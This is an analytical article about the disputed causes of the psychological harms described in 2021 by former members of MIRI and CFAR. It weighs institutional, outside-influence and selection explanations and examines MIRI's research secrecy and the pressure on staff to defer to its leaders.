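# What caused the harms that former MIRI and CFAR members described in 2021: the competing explanations

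## The organizations, the people and the 2021 posts

The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI) and the Center for Applied Rationality (CFAR) are nonprofits in Berkeley, California. MIRI studies how to keep advanced artificial intelligence from causing a catastrophe, and CFAR teaches reasoning techniques at workshops. In October 2021 Jessica Taylor, a former MIRI researcher, published an account of her years in and around the two organizations. She described secrecy about research, pressure to accept the leaders' views, and several mental breakdowns, including her own. A pseudonymous writer then added an account of CFAR. Taylor's best-known critic agreed that a cluster of breakdowns had happened but disagreed with her about the cause, which is still disputed. Some people blame the way the organizations operated, some blame a few people outside them, and others suspect that such circles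 attract people who were already at risk.

### MIRI, CFAR and the circle around them

Both organizations belong to the rationalist community, which grew up around the LessWrong forum and Eliezer Yudkowsky's essays on reasoning (the "Sequences"). MIRI is the older of the two. Between 2015 and 2017, its researchers worked mostly on mathematics they thought a safe AI would need, for example, how a reasoner should assign probabilities to mathematical statements it has not yet proved.

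In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Jessica Taylor (2021) explains why she took a job at MIRI. She had a master's degree from Stanford and an offer from Google, but she accepted lower pay at MIRI because she thought AI alignment, getting AI systems to do what people actually want, mattered more than anything she would do at Google. She also wanted to work with people who built their lives around the ideas in the Sequences. She writes that some people already worried in 2015 that MIRI was a "cult", but this did not bother her much at the time because an unusual ideology seemed fine to her as long as it was reasonable.

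CFAR began in 2012. It ran public workshops, but its staff cared most about a fairly small number of participants who might do a great deal of good, particularly on AI risk. In *We run the Center for Applied Rationality, AMA* (2019), CFAR's staff invited questions and offered to explain why they did so much recruiting and education for AI alignment research and "wouldn't be happy doing only that". Some of this recruiting served MIRI directly. While Taylor worked at MIRI, CFAR ran a summer program to find researchers for MIRI, and its staff watched for promising people at ordinary workshops. The larger effort, a series of workshops on AI risk for computer scientists, came mainly after she left.

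People disagree about how far "MIRI/CFAR" can be treated as one thing. In the 2021 discussion, one former employee insisted that the two had different goals, structures and working days, and that their typical employees seldom dealt with each other. Another participant thought this went too far, since lunch alone often brought the two staffs together. Evidence about one organization, such as a secrecy rule at MIRI or a complaint about psychological coaching at CFAR, is a poor guide to the other unless the same people or habits were present in both.

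A much larger, loosely defined group surrounded the two staffs. CFAR used five or ten volunteers at a time for its workshops, month after month, and invited different people to different events. Friends, housemates and former workshop guests joined the conversations. Taylor writes that she and many others spent most of their social lives "in the community", and that some of her most important friendships, including one with a housemate, grew out of a shared interest in psychological self-improvement. Bloomberg described the same scene more harshly in March 2023. *Abuse in LessWrong and rationalist communities in Bloomberg* (2023) quotes a passage in which rationalists gather around MIRI or CFAR employees, live together, and spend house parties "debugging" each other. Debugging was CFAR's word for a conversation in which one person helps another find and fix a psychological obstacle. Bloomberg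 describes the party version as a confrontational style of interrogation.

Taylor concedes that this blurriness weakens any charge against the organizations. Some of the people whose breakdowns she mentions never worked for MIRI or CFAR, and she calls such cases "hard to attribute to the organizations themselves". There are few cases among employees. Including everyone who volunteered, came to a workshop or lived with someone who did adds more cases, but it also adds several hundred people, and some severe mental illness would occur in a group of that size anyway.

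### The people

Taylor was a researcher at MIRI from 2015 until June 2017. Her boss was Nate Soares, then MIRI's executive director. Yudkowsky co-founded MIRI and was its leading thinker, and his view of the danger from AI shaped the attitudes of most people who worked there.

Anna Salamon co-founded CFAR. Taylor calls her the head of CFAR at the time, although someone else held the title of executive director for part of the period.

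Michael Vassar had headed MIRI when it was still the Singularity Institute. By 2017 he was a critic of both organizations and talked often with Taylor and several of her friends. Scott Alexander is a psychiatrist who writes the widely read blog *Astral Codex Ten* and previously wrote *Slate Star Codex*. He knows Vassar well and describes their relations as cordial, but he holds Vassar responsible for a good deal of harm.

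Ziz LaSota, a blogger who usually goes by Ziz, came to believe that CFAR was corrupt and formed a small group outside it. Asterisk's *Why Are There So Many Rationalist Cults?* reports that this group has been linked to six violent deaths. The deaths came after the 2021 posts, so nobody writing that autumn was responding to them.

### The posts and their reception

The 2021 posts began with an account of a different organization, Leverage Research, a nonprofit with its own ties to the rationalist community. Zoe Curzi, a former member, published an account of the psychological harm she had suffered there, which the EA Forum dates to 13 October 2021. Aella, a writer in the rationalist scene, commented that established rationalist communities had excellent norms that prevented that sort of thing. Taylor thought this was plainly false and answered that most of what people found bad about Leverage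 had also happened around MIRI and CFAR in the same years.

Taylor's post went up on 16 October, according to GreaterWrong (2021), an alternative front end for LessWrong. It goes through Curzi's account point by point and compares it with Taylor's own memories. She says Curzi's example and the friendly response to it made her less afraid to write.

Two comments under the post shaped the later discussion. In one, Alexander argued that the main cause of the breakdowns was Vassar and the circle around him, and that Taylor had left this out. He added an update after speaking with Vassar, who rejected this assessment. In the other, a writer using the name PhoenixFriend discussed debugging and power inside CFAR. Taylor edited her post to point readers to that comment.

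On 18 December 2021 Taylor published *Occupational Infohazards*, a long reply to Alexander. The community uses "infohazard" to mean information that people keep secret because they think it would do harm if it spread. Taylor argued that the job itself had exposed her to frightening ideas and then discouraged her from talking about them. The dispute was still going in April 2026, when a post titled *Evil is bad, actually* restated the case against Vassar.

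LessWrong readers vote posts and comments up or down, and the site displays the total. A single vote can count for more than one point. Taylor reports in *Occupational Infohazards* that her first post stood above +200 before Alexander commented. When she wrote in December, it had fallen to +61 and his comment stood at +382. She took the figures to mean that people felt the comment had discredited her. A later copy of the GreaterWrong listing shows her post at 95, with 949 comments.

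That reading is probably right but incomplete. Early readers had liked the post, and a drop of around 140 points or more takes many downvotes or withdrawn upvotes. Some people also gave their reasons, including Yudkowsky, who said that leaving Vassar out was an oversight large enough to be misleading. But the total doesn't show why each person voted. Some may have thought Taylor was wrong about the cause, others may have believed the whole post but resented the comparison with Leverage, and others may just have wanted Alexander's comment to be seen.

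LessWrong's moderators knew about this weakness. They said that threads of this kind tended to go badly under the ordinary voting system, and with Taylor's agreement they used her December post to test two separate votes, one for a comment's overall value and one for agreement with it. One participant explained that when two people remembered an event differently, he would upvote both because he was glad they were discussing it, but mark agreement with neither because he had no inside information. Most voters in October must also have lacked inside information, and they had only one kind of vote. The +382 is decent evidence of which story the forum found more useful or more believable, but not of what happened in 2017.

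### Three explanations

The *institutional explanation* attributes the harms mainly to how MIRI and CFAR operated and what they asked people to believe. Taylor gives the strongest version. Suppose an employer persuades a young researcher that AI may soon kill everyone, that she is one of very few people who can prevent it, and that a careless blog post could hasten it. Suppose the employer also tells her not to ask colleagues what they are working on, and discourages her from talking to critics who think these claims are exaggerated. If she believes what she is told, she has good reason for dread and almost no one to check her beliefs with.

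Taylor writes that during her psychosis she believed she had started a world war and created hell. She calls the belief about hell a natural extension of scenarios her job required her to think about. In her view, the main problem was having such dark ideas while being unable to discuss them most of the time. She also says she has heard of two former MIRI employees who became psychotic without having much to do with Vassar or LaSota.

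Alexander's *outside-influence explanation* starts from two facts that Taylor grants and that need explaining if the workplace was the cause. Most people around MIRI and CFAR did not have psychotic breaks, and some of those who broke down had never been employees. Alexander argues that most of the people affected, perhaps all, had been involved with Vassar's circle or with LaSota's. In Vassar's circle, he says, people learned to see ordinary society and its institutions as corrupt, took psychedelic drugs, and came to distrust psychiatrists, so someone who began to lose touch with reality was less likely to get help. MIRI and CFAR would then be connected to the breakdowns because this circle recruited from their staff and friends. Alexander acknowledged that he lacked hard evidence for parts of this, and Vassar denies it.

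Zack Davis, a LessWrong writer and a friend of Vassar's, gave a third answer in the comments under *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*. He suspected that any correlation between talking to Vassar and having psychiatric trouble was "a selection effect rather than causal", because Vassar had once told him that he deliberately sought out people who score high on psychoticism, a personality trait in the psychologist Hans Eysenck's theory. Someone who seeks out people with unusual minds will know more people who later fall ill, even if he harms none of them. This is the *selection explanation*: people already at risk were drawn to certain groups or individuals, and the link with breakdowns is not causal.

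Davis used the argument to defend Vassar, but it can be used to defend MIRI just as well. An organization that asks people to give up a good salary for a strange and alarming idea will not hire a random sample of programmers. Taylor makes a similar point about herself when she writes that a person inclined to trust her own judgment over an organization's story probably would not have been hired.

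The three accounts make different predictions, at least roughly. If the workplace caused the harm, breakdowns should also appear among employees who had no contact with Vassar or LaSota, and should become more common as MIRI grew more secretive. If outside influence caused it, breakdowns should be concentrated among people who had contact with those circles, wherever they worked, and should come after that contact. If selection explains the pattern, many of these people should have shown signs of trouble before they met anyone involved. The causes could also have combined. A vulnerable person might take a frightening job, meet persuasive critics of her employer, use drugs and stop sleeping, all within a year, and there would then be no good way to single out one cause.

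Taylor leans toward a mixture of explanations, and her position is milder than many of her readers thought. In her first post, she cautioned against blame because many people, including her, had contributed to the problem. She asked readers not to look for scapegoats, since singling people out makes others less willing to talk and produces no justice. In December she named many more people, because Alexander had by then named Vassar, but she repeated that structural factors were critical and wrote that Soares had not acted especially badly compared with others in positions of authority. She wrote in *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* that "I'm not sad that I went to work at MIRI," and she had no reason to believe that Google or a university would have been better for her career or her intellectual well-being.

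### What kind of evidence exists

Nearly all of the testimony is from memory. Taylor left MIRI and fell ill in 2017 and wrote in 2021, and most of the people who confirmed or contradicted her were also recalling events from at least four years earlier. Part of her testimony covers weeks when she says she was having delusions. She sometimes notes her uncertainty. For example, she says she only vaguely recalls how hard CFAR's staff worked.

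In December, Taylor wrote that Soares had complained about Vassar distracting "his" employees from their work. Soares replied that he had been talking about somebody else. Taylor added this correction to the post and acknowledged that she could not remember who had told her it was Vassar. The error is small, but the remark is one of the few that would directly connect MIRI's management with the quarrel over Vassar.

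There is some corroboration, but little written evidence from the time. A colleague whose time at MIRI matched Taylor's almost exactly agreed with a good part of her description and remembered some of it differently, and several CFAR employees answered under their own names. Davis quoted a message that Vassar sent him on 9 October 2017, around the time of Taylor's breakdown, and reported searching his old email for a word that Alexander had associated with Vassar's circle. Alexander described emails of his own from the period but did not quote them. Otherwise, readers have to decide whom to believe, and hardly any of the main witnesses were detached observers. Taylor and Davis are friends of Vassar's. Alexander noted that as a psychiatrist he was "obviously biased" about people who distrust psychiatry. Soares and Salamon were answering for organizations that they had led.

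Commenters tried to work out whether the circle had more mental illness than expected, but no one knew how many people to count as members. For comparison, they used surveys of depression and anxiety among graduate students, which are little help in estimating rates of psychosis, a much rarer condition.

No independent inquiry appears to have taken place. An outside investigator with access to staff and records could have settled some of these points, such as who had been in contact with whom and when. The nearest thing on record is a meeting mentioned in July 2025 in the comments under Benjamin Hoffman's *Three Missing Cakes, or One Turbulent Critic?* (2025). Hoffman is a friend of Taylor's and a longtime critic of the community's institutions. One commenter remembered a CFAR "postmortem" with a lot of in-person discussion but did not recall anyone writing it up. He thought that all but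 one of the attendees had worked at CFAR in some sense; Hoffman, who was not invited, knew of at least three who had not. Neither said whether the 2017 breakdowns were on the agenda.

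## Secrecy about research at MIRI

Taylor and Soares agree that MIRI became more secretive about its research while she worked there. They disagree about how strict the new rules were, who asked for them, and whether a researcher could reasonably have drawn Taylor's frightening conclusions. Much of the institutional explanation depends on these points, because Taylor counts the secrecy among the main causes of her illness.

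The change followed a shift in expectations about artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI about as capable as a human in all areas. In early 2017 Taylor attended a conference at Asilomar, in California, where she remembers another guest saying that a "short timelines bug" was going around. Timelines are estimates of when someone will build AGI. A prominent researcher was apparently persuading people that it was only 5 to 15 years away, and Taylor says the leaders of MIRI and CFAR also came to expect it sooner. Later that year MIRI (2017) told donors that its view of the strategic situation had changed and that it was starting new lines of research alongside its older mathematical work.

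### The rules Taylor describes

In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, Taylor writes that many of her colleagues had secret projects and that she learned almost nothing about them. She says MIRI told her and the other researchers not even to ask each other what they were working on, because, as she heard it, a question might force someone to admit to having a secret project. This has some logic, since if only people with something to hide decline to answer, declining gives them away. The secret is safe only if nobody asks or everybody sometimes refuses. Researchers were supposed to describe their work instead to an executive, whom Taylor later identified as Soares, and he would connect people whose projects were similar.

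She also wanted to publish a blog post estimating when AGI would arrive. People she doesn't name discouraged her on the grounds that a real conversation about timelines among rationalists would make AI come sooner. She doesn't explain how, but presumably a good argument that AGI is near would draw talent and money into building it. The worry fits her case poorly, because Taylor thought AGI was probably not coming soon. A post arguing for that would, if anything, have reduced people's enthusiasm, though it might have provoked replies that increased it. The post would have resembled forecasting work that she published later, and she invites readers to judge for themselves how dangerous that work is.

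In December 2021 Taylor added that Yudkowsky had recently called AGI timelines "not great for one's mental health", which she took as a new reason for keeping quiet about them. A commenter objected that Yudkowsky meant thinking about timelines, not voicing them. Taylor replied that he had given it as a reason why voicing his own feelings might be unwise. She seems to have read the sentence correctly, but he wrote it years after she left, and it is not evidence of what anyone told her in 2017.

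Some of the secret work was mathematical. MIRI studied decision theory, including how an ideal agent should respond to threats. In the game of Chicken, two drivers speed toward each other and the one who swerves loses. A driver who visibly throws away the steering wheel forces the other to swerve. According to *Occupational Infohazards*, MIRI's leaders were considering models that generalize this tactic to agents who commit themselves in advance and extort each other, and they treated the details as an infohazard. Taylor says the harm they expected from disclosure was mostly unspecified. She connects their caution with Yudkowsky's alarmed reaction, years earlier, to "Roko's basilisk", a LessWrong thought experiment about a future AI that punishes people who did not help to create it. Soares replied only to passages that cited him personally, and he did not address this one.

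Taylor also writes that, years before the events of 2017, MIRI pressured its members to sign a non-disclosure agreement as part of a legal dispute. She says nobody pressured her to sign one. An agreement tied to a legal dispute is weak evidence of how MIRI handled research, and her case would be about as strong without it.

Taylor complained more broadly that people constantly encouraged her to think about the harm that publishing might do, but not about the good it might do or the harm that concealment might do. She thought MIRI was putting secrecy ahead of a decent pace of research, which made little sense for an organization that hoped to solve alignment before others built AGI. A friend who visited MIRI briefly thought it cared most about not being responsible for a dangerous AI. Taylor's best example of MIRI's leaders looking after her was that they referred her to Salamon for advice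 on the psychological side of keeping secrets. She didn't take up the referral because she didn't trust Salamon to put her interests or MIRI's mission first.

### Soares's version

Soares replied under *Occupational Infohazards*, warning that his own memory was fallible too. He thought Taylor had made the policy sound much more top-down than it was. He remembered various researchers wanting to do some closed research, which led to a long discussion about what a project could keep private. A project leader could keep results and research directions private. The list of participants was harder to settle, because a team that openly named its members might expose another team that wanted to keep its membership private. At one point, trying to get everyone back to research, he told a group of the researchers to come to him if they were having trouble.

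Taylor then came to Soares with more questions about whom she could ask about what. He recalls telling her to work on what she wanted, with whatever privacy she wanted. He also recalls saying that anyone who needed her on a closed project would let her know, perhaps through him. He guesses that her no-asking rule comes from one of these conversations, in which people may well have said that nobody should have to reveal closed work, though he did not consider that a central point. He says that MIRI had changed only the defaults and that she remained free to publicize her own research with his full support.

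Taylor replied that she specifically remembered leadership announcing the policy at a meeting. She thought it was bad enough to complain about, and said MIRI might have changed it afterward. She acknowledged that not everyone remembers such a rule, but said that Yudkowsky had not disputed in a recent conversation that it was the policy at some point.

These memories overlap more than the tone of the exchange suggests. Soares confirms the purpose of the rule and his role as go-between, but disputes that it was an order. Both could be reporting honestly, since an executive who says "come to me if you're having trouble" may think he is offering help while his staff hear a procedure. Soares also mentions that, a few years earlier, he had corrected a similarly top-down picture in a post by Evan Hubinger, another AI safety researcher, so Taylor was not alone in getting that impression. Most likely,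 something close to a no-asking rule existed in 2017, perhaps only briefly, and the researchers who wanted closed projects were partly responsible for it.

Soares's assurance about publishing is harder to reconcile with the fact that the timelines post was discouraged. He may not have discouraged it himself, or he may not have counted a forecast as research. But even if her boss says she can publish what she likes, a researcher can't easily use that freedom when others around her say a blog post could endanger the world.

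### The AGI-design exchange

The most disputed anecdote is Taylor's account of a conversation with Soares. She says he told her that the pieces needed to make AGI were probably already out there and that someone just had to put them together. He would not say how, because he thought that would be dangerous, but he encouraged her to figure it out herself and said she was capable of it.

She found this absurd. She had helped write a machine learning paper, but designing an AGI was far beyond her. She compares the situation to a machine learning class where the final project is to build a working AGI and students may not ask for hints. She inferred that Soares was implying he already had a design, and concluded that to join MIRI's inner ring she would have to pretend to have one too.

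Soares believes she has conflated things he said for different purposes. He remembers an argument about timelines in which she said AGI would not arrive in their lifetimes, and he tried to get her to accept that nobody could be confident of this without positive knowledge, which the field lacked. In exasperation he said that, for all anyone knew, researchers had already published every insight needed to build it, and someone only had to put them together. He meant this as a possibility she couldn't rule out, and did not think it especially likely.

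Soares guesses that the encouragement came from an exercise he had been recommending for a couple of years. Every six months or so, a researcher opens a text file and tries to write pseudocode (a program sketched in ordinary language) for a friendly AI, ignoring limits on computing power. Nobody expects to succeed, but the attempt shows the researcher where she is confused and therefore what to work on next. Soares remembered Taylor recommending this exercise, or a more general version of it, to people who might join MIRI. He suspects that he referred to it in shorthand and that she missed the reference. He told her that he had never believed she could produce a workable AGI design and had never meant to imply that he had one, and he apologized for the miscommunication.

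Several commenters had reached a similar reading. One said that if a supervisor had asked him for an AGI design, he would have thought about what extra abilities might make existing systems more general, and would have expected at most a fifth of his ideas to be useful. He would have questioned the supervisor's sanity only if the supervisor had insisted on a design that worked. Another thought the assignment was reasonable if a promising research direction was enough to satisfy it. A third said the story as told contradicts itself, because it would be odd to withhold a design as too dangerous to share and then urge an employee to reinvent it. He took this as a sign that at least one of the two had badly misunderstood the other.

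Taylor's answer to the commenters is good but limited. People have been producing AGI designs that don't work since the field began, and she had come up with some herself as a student. Another failed design would not be evidence that the pieces for a working one were available, and sharing it would not be dangerous. So if the exercise was supposed to support Soares's claim about the pieces, it had to be about a design that would work. She conceded more to Soares, editing the post to record that he had not meant to call the claim probable and had not believed that either of them was likely to produce a workable design. She still thought her interpretation had been reasonable at the time, partly because he was also talking about AGI arriving within 20 years.

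Taylor's argument works only if the remark and the exercise belonged together, and Soares's account gives each a sensible separate purpose. His version is more plausible on the whole, because it explains why a research director would say such things without requiring the director to have made a claim that would have been very hard to back up. But Soares was reconstructing too. He wasn't certain that he had identified the right conversation, and much of his explanation is explicitly a guess. Taylor's wording also became weaker. A commenter quoted her summary as originally saying that she had been given "the claim that MIRI already knew about a working AGI design", whereas the edited version says the exchange implied this.

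Even if Soares is right about what he meant, the secrecy probably made the misunderstanding worse. In most workplaces, if a boss hints at an astonishing discovery and then refuses to explain it, an employee can assume there is nothing to it. Employees at MIRI in 2017 couldn't assume that, because people there did have projects they wouldn't discuss. Taylor says she could have asked more clarifying questions, but that doing so "felt expensive" under the stress she describes.

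### A secret that protects itself

Taylor also argues more generally that MIRI asked a lot of its employees and donors on the basis of extraordinary claims about its likely impact, but withheld the information they needed to check those claims because it was supposedly dangerous. They couldn't judge whether it was dangerous without seeing it, or at least the reasoning behind that judgment, which MIRI also withheld. Taylor concludes that MIRI was in effect asking people to submit to its leaders' personal authority.

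Taylor thinks people can prove they have secret knowledge without revealing it. In the 15th and 16th centuries, mathematicians kept their methods to themselves but proved they had them by winning public contests. People at MIRI who hinted at special knowledge of AGI could have won bets or persuaded people who disagreed with them, but she says they did neither. A commenter replied that an organization that feared speeding up AGI would naturally say nothing to outsiders. Taylor answered that such an organization had no right to expect to be believed, and that she was being asked to do research on the assumption that AGI was near without seeing why.

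Taylor goes further and argues that withholding information from researchers makes more sense if someone suspects their motives, which led her to wonder about her own. The same commenter replied that a security policy can have many reasons unrelated to motives. That seems right, since even a careful, well-meaning researcher can mention something secret at a party. Taylor said only that the other explanations she had heard at MIRI had not persuaded her.

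The case for secrecy begins with the fact that a lab can publish a withheld result later but cannot take back a published one. In his 2021 reply, Soares wrote that alignment research is sometimes intertwined with research that makes AI more capable, and that people should, as a strong default, not publicize insights that advance capabilities because of the harm to everyone else. Someone who accepts this will want to keep results private even before anyone knows how dangerous they are. That unavoidably reduces outside scrutiny to some extent, and Taylor's argument would count equally against any organization that kept dangerous research secret for good reasons. Her argument does show that such an organization needs another way to earn trust, such as a reviewer who can see everything.

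MIRI explained its secrecy publicly, but late. In November 2018, Soares (2018) explained in *2018 Update* some of the thinking behind what he called a recent decision to share less research by default, under the label "nondisclosed-by-default". MIRI's *November 2018 Newsletter* (2018) described the decision as covering new results, but it also pointed readers to new public work on alignment and decision theory, so MIRI had not stopped publishing. MIRI's *2018 in review* (2019) described the policy as applying to its research overall.

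From then on, outsiders could at least examine the general argument for secrecy, which weakens Taylor's claim that MIRI withheld the justification along with the research. But this did not help Taylor, who had left 17 months earlier. Soares later recalled that MIRI switched to nondisclosure while Taylor worked there, but in late 2018 he called the decision recent. Perhaps the practice began informally in a few projects and became policy later, which would fit his description of researchers asking for it.

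Soares's public explanation also made the case for software engineers to join MIRI. Those engineers would have had to decide without seeing most of the new results, relying instead on general arguments, MIRI's reputation and its own reports of how things were going. MIRI reported that 2018 had been a great year and that research had "continued apace". In a later passage that Taylor quotes in *Occupational Infohazards*, MIRI wrote that 2020 had seen "limited progress" in the research its leaders had been most excited about, the directions begun in 2017, and that they were looking for more promising paths.

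Taylor treats this as confirmation that Soares had no workable AGI design. A commenter objected that the passage isn't about AGI designs, and by then the point was moot because Soares denied ever having had one. The report is more relevant to whether people could check MIRI's claims. The two statements don't strictly contradict each other, since a team can work hard for years on something that then disappoints. But a donor reading the cheerful statement in 2019 couldn't tell how well the secret research was going. MIRI did publish the bad news, though, which an organization intent on protecting its leaders' authority might have avoided. The disappointing outcome doesn't prove that the secrecy was a mistake, because the reasons for it have to be judged by what MIRI could have known in 2017. But it does mean that secrecy deprived MIRI of criticism and trust without producing the research success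 that might have made up for the loss.

Taylor believes the secrecy hurt MIRI's research considerably. She says MIRI has produced far fewer good publications since 2017, and she doubts that its private work was as good as its earlier public work, though she admits that disillusionment may have influenced her view.

A former colleague who left MIRI when Taylor did, and for about the same reasons, agrees with her that the work was hard to check. In a comment on *Occupational Infohazards*, he wrote that people they respected had decided the world would end very soon and were making it extremely difficult for the two of them to check that work, which he found stressful. He mentions parts of MIRI behind doors that he "wasn't allowed through". Another commenter had noticed the same problem secondhand at the time and thought it had done real harm to the community. This is probably the best support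 for Taylor's argument, because it comes from someone who rejected other parts of her account. He thought, for instance, that the content of MIRI's research had little to do with her breakdown.

Soares's own endorsement of a witness is less informative. In a first, shorter reply to Taylor, Soares said that she was truthfully reporting her experiences as she recalled them, that he felt misunderstood on a few specific claims, and that a comment by a user called orthonormal more or less matched his recollections. He did not say which claims about secrecy he accepted. He did say that he and Taylor had regularly misunderstood each other before she left, which is consistent with the confusion over the AGI design.

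### Fear of retaliation

Secrecy also affected what Taylor thought might happen if she spoke out. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR*, she says she had paranoid fantasies that a MIRI executive would assassinate her. She calls these fantasies extreme and "definitely reflective of a cognitive error", and says she would have bet strongly against their coming true. But she thought the people around her had contributed slightly to the fear. When she mentioned possibly blowing the whistle on MIRI, an acquaintance suggested that she talk to Chelsea Manning, who went to prison for leaking US military documents.

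Her December post put the danger more strongly, saying in its summary that she "had reason to fear for my life" if she published some criticisms of MIRI. She based this on a rumor from a Google employee on the edge of the scene, who had told her that researchers at the Singularity Institute, as MIRI was then called, had once discussed whether it might be right to assassinate AGI developers who came too close to success. Taylor says there were no concrete plans and that she never heard such a discussion herself. A member of MIRI's nontechnical staff complained that she introduced this as a rumor but, a paragraph later, wrote as if the discussions had certainly taken place. Taylor replied that she thought the rumor was unlikely to be false, partly because of a later conversation about it with someone from MIRI, but she gave no details.

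That is very weak evidence for so serious a claim, and it should carry almost no weight as a description of MIRI. It may still help explain Taylor's state of mind, since a rumor is more frightening to someone who already believes her employer thinks the wrong blog post could endanger the world. She came close to saying this herself in her reply to Soares, where she called assassination a "remote possibility" and said that her picture of the threats had been "pretty wrong at the time", so that she had been more afraid than she needed to be.

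Her other fears were more ordinary and more plausible. In 2021 she worried about embarrassing public criticism and about money. A representative of a grantmaker that had funded her organization had told her the organization would be more likely to get funding if she wrote fewer "accusatory" posts, although she wasn't sure she believed this. A relative worried that she was burning bridges. Soares seems to have been aware of the problem. Before posting his long reply, he asked whether she objected to a critical response from her former boss, and she said she didn't.

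### MIRI's practice after the 2018 policy

Whatever the policy covered, it did not stop staff from talking to the public. In *I'm Buck Shlegeris, I do research and outreach at MIRI, AMA*, Shlegeris, then a MIRI researcher, invited questions for Tuesday 19 November, which must have been in 2019. He wrote that he would give his own views and would not, as a rule, run his answers past anyone else at MIRI. An employee who expected punishment for a careless remark would hardly have offered this. But he could share his opinions freely and still keep research results to himself, so the AMA is better evidence about whether there was a climate of fear than about the secrecy.

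In December 2021, Soares still thought it was a mistake for AI companies to publish advances in capability, and he credited some of them with getting better at keeping their newest results private. But he regretted being less than fully candid in official statements on MIRI's blog, and he said he would try to stop.

*Thomas Kwa's MIRI research experience*, a public dialogue on LessWrong, covers Kwa's work at MIRI between September 2022 and September 2023. The interviewer begins by asking whom he worked with and what problem he was working on, and Kwa names his four teammates. Taylor says that in 2017 she was not supposed to ask even a colleague in the same office what problem they were working on, and Soares remembers researchers debating whether a project could keep private who was working on it. The openness of Kwa's team is compatible with a policy that left such choices to project leaders,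 and it remains unclear whether MIRI ever formally withdrew the 2018 default.

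## Pressure to share the leaders' views at MIRI

Secrecy is easier to live with if people can openly doubt what they can't check. Taylor says doing so at MIRI had bad consequences. In *My experience at and around MIRI and CFAR* and *Occupational Infohazards*, she describes people pressing her to accept the leaders' views about when AGI would arrive, how dangerous it was to discuss, and who was worth listening to. Soares remembers encouraging her to think for herself. Much of the evidence consists of single remarks that two people recall differently, and some of the most striking remarks came from people with no authority over her job.

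### Timelines and deference to Yudkowsky

Taylor says people put "quite a lot of effort" into convincing her that AGI was probably coming soon, and told her she was endangering the world by talking openly about AI, even in the abstract, without describing any new algorithm. She doesn't say who they were or how often they tried. Soares remembers at least one such conversation, the argument about timelines that led to his remark about the pieces of AGI. He was arguing about evidence, and she could have answered him.

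The warning about talking openly, by contrast, gives someone who doubts the forecast a reason not to explain her doubts, but no reason to change her mind. If enough doubters accept the warning, everyone else hears mostly from people who expect AGI soon, and agreement looks broader than it is.

Someone in the community, who may or may not have worked at MIRI, made a cruder appeal, telling Taylor that if she thought AGI probably wasn't coming soon, she must think she was better than Yudkowsky at "meta-rationality", roughly the skill of judging how far to trust one's own reasoning and other people's. Presumably, Yudkowsky was supposed to have thought hard about the question, so anyone who disagreed was either wrong or claiming to be a better judge than he was. Taylor took the remark as an accusation that she was making "a massive claim of my own specialness".

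The argument is bad, because a person can have a good reason to doubt one forecast without being a better thinker in general. Taylor later added that Yudkowsky would "aggressively disagree" with this way of reasoning, as would anyone who thinks in the style of the Sequences. The remark is therefore weak evidence of what MIRI's leaders taught, but it suggests that some admirers used Yudkowsky's reputation to win arguments.

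It can be hard to tell whether someone was persuaded by an argument or deferred to others. Taylor remembers one person who noticed that his AGI timelines only ever got shorter and decided to make the whole change at once. The reasoning is sound if he was responding to evidence, because a forecaster who can predict the direction of his next revision should already have made it. But if he was responding to the growing number of people around him who expected AGI soon, he was only adopting the group's opinion faster.

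None of this seems to have changed Taylor's own forecast. In 2021 she still thought many people's timelines were too short, which doesn't fit a simple story in which MIRI convinced her that the world was about to end. But she felt guiltier about disagreeing. She describes a high degree of scrupulosity, or obsessive fear of doing wrong, about writing anything even slightly critical of the community. For months she worried that she was "destroying everything" by following certain thoughts and not giving the party line the benefit of the doubt. She could be frightened without being convinced, because if there was even a modest chance that the leaders were right, and everyone's life was at stake, disagreeing out loud could seem reckless.

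### The "downvote" remark

In 2017 Vassar was discussing the strengths and weaknesses of various people's thinking, including that of leaders at MIRI and CFAR. Taylor writes that Salamon then said Vassar was causing someone else at MIRI to "downvote Eliezer in his head". As Taylor understood it, Salamon thought this was bad because the community would no longer agree on who its leaders were. People would then fail to act on their own goals (akrasia) because they would have no single leader in their heads telling them what to do. Taylor and some of her friends thought this sounded "culty".

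This report has Salamon's later explanation only from an edit Taylor made to her own first post. Salamon said she had been worried about bias, because Vassar was selectively causing downvotes and not upvotes. Someone who hears only about a leader's mistakes will end up with a lower opinion of him than the full record supports, even if every criticism is true. This concern is ordinary and doesn't imply that anyone should defer to Yudkowsky.

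Taylor still says that, from what she heard at the time, the main concern seemed to be coordination around a common leader. Her version includes a connection with akrasia. A worry about bias wouldn't explain that connection, and it would be an odd thing to make up. Salamon probably did say something about coordination, and she may have been worried about bias too. However, Taylor repeats the leadership version in *Occupational Infohazards* and leaves out Salamon's explanation.

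A commenter there said Taylor had badly mischaracterized his words twice. He put the chance that any given summary of hers was a misinterpretation at over 50%, partly because he thought she tended to summarize the remarks she found most surprising or objectionable. He suggested she write that people had said things she "interpreted to mean" something. His estimate seems too harsh as a general rule, but the advice suits this case. The phrase about downvoting is probably close to what Salamon said, while the rest is Taylor's paraphrase.

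Taylor acknowledges that a similar view of leadership is common at startups. By her account, the investor Peter Thiel believes that workers need to know who the leader is, partly so that they know whom to blame if things go badly. But a startup's employees can follow a founder's decisions while privately thinking he is often wrong. The complaint Taylor reports was about a researcher's private opinion of Yudkowsky. If she understood the complaint correctly, it was bad to discourage such opinions at a research organization, where noticing the leader's mistakes is part of the job.

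### Contact with critics

Taylor also says people discouraged her from engaging with critics of MIRI's outlook. Her main example is Vassar, who she says gave her more helpful information in 2017 than anyone else, largely by criticizing MIRI's ideology. According to her, Salamon complained that Vassar was attacking ideologies and people that others relied on as "coordination points", and hyperbolically called him "the devil".

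Taylor claimed that Soares had complained about Vassar distracting employees. Soares corrected this and recalled a different visitor, a non-researcher who spent a lot of time in the office talking with one of the researchers (not Taylor). Soares took the researcher aside and asked whether they wanted these conversations or just couldn't politely leave. The researcher said they wanted them, and Soares let the matter drop.

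He was less sure what he had said about Vassar, but thought he would have told anyone who asked that he had little intellectual respect for him. He also thought it quite plausible that he had told Taylor, unprompted, that she was spending a lot of office time talking with Vassar and that he didn't expect this to help her get back to research that met his standards. But he was confident that he had never told anyone not to talk to someone else, and he remembered adding caveats such as "just because I wouldn't doesn't mean you shouldn't".

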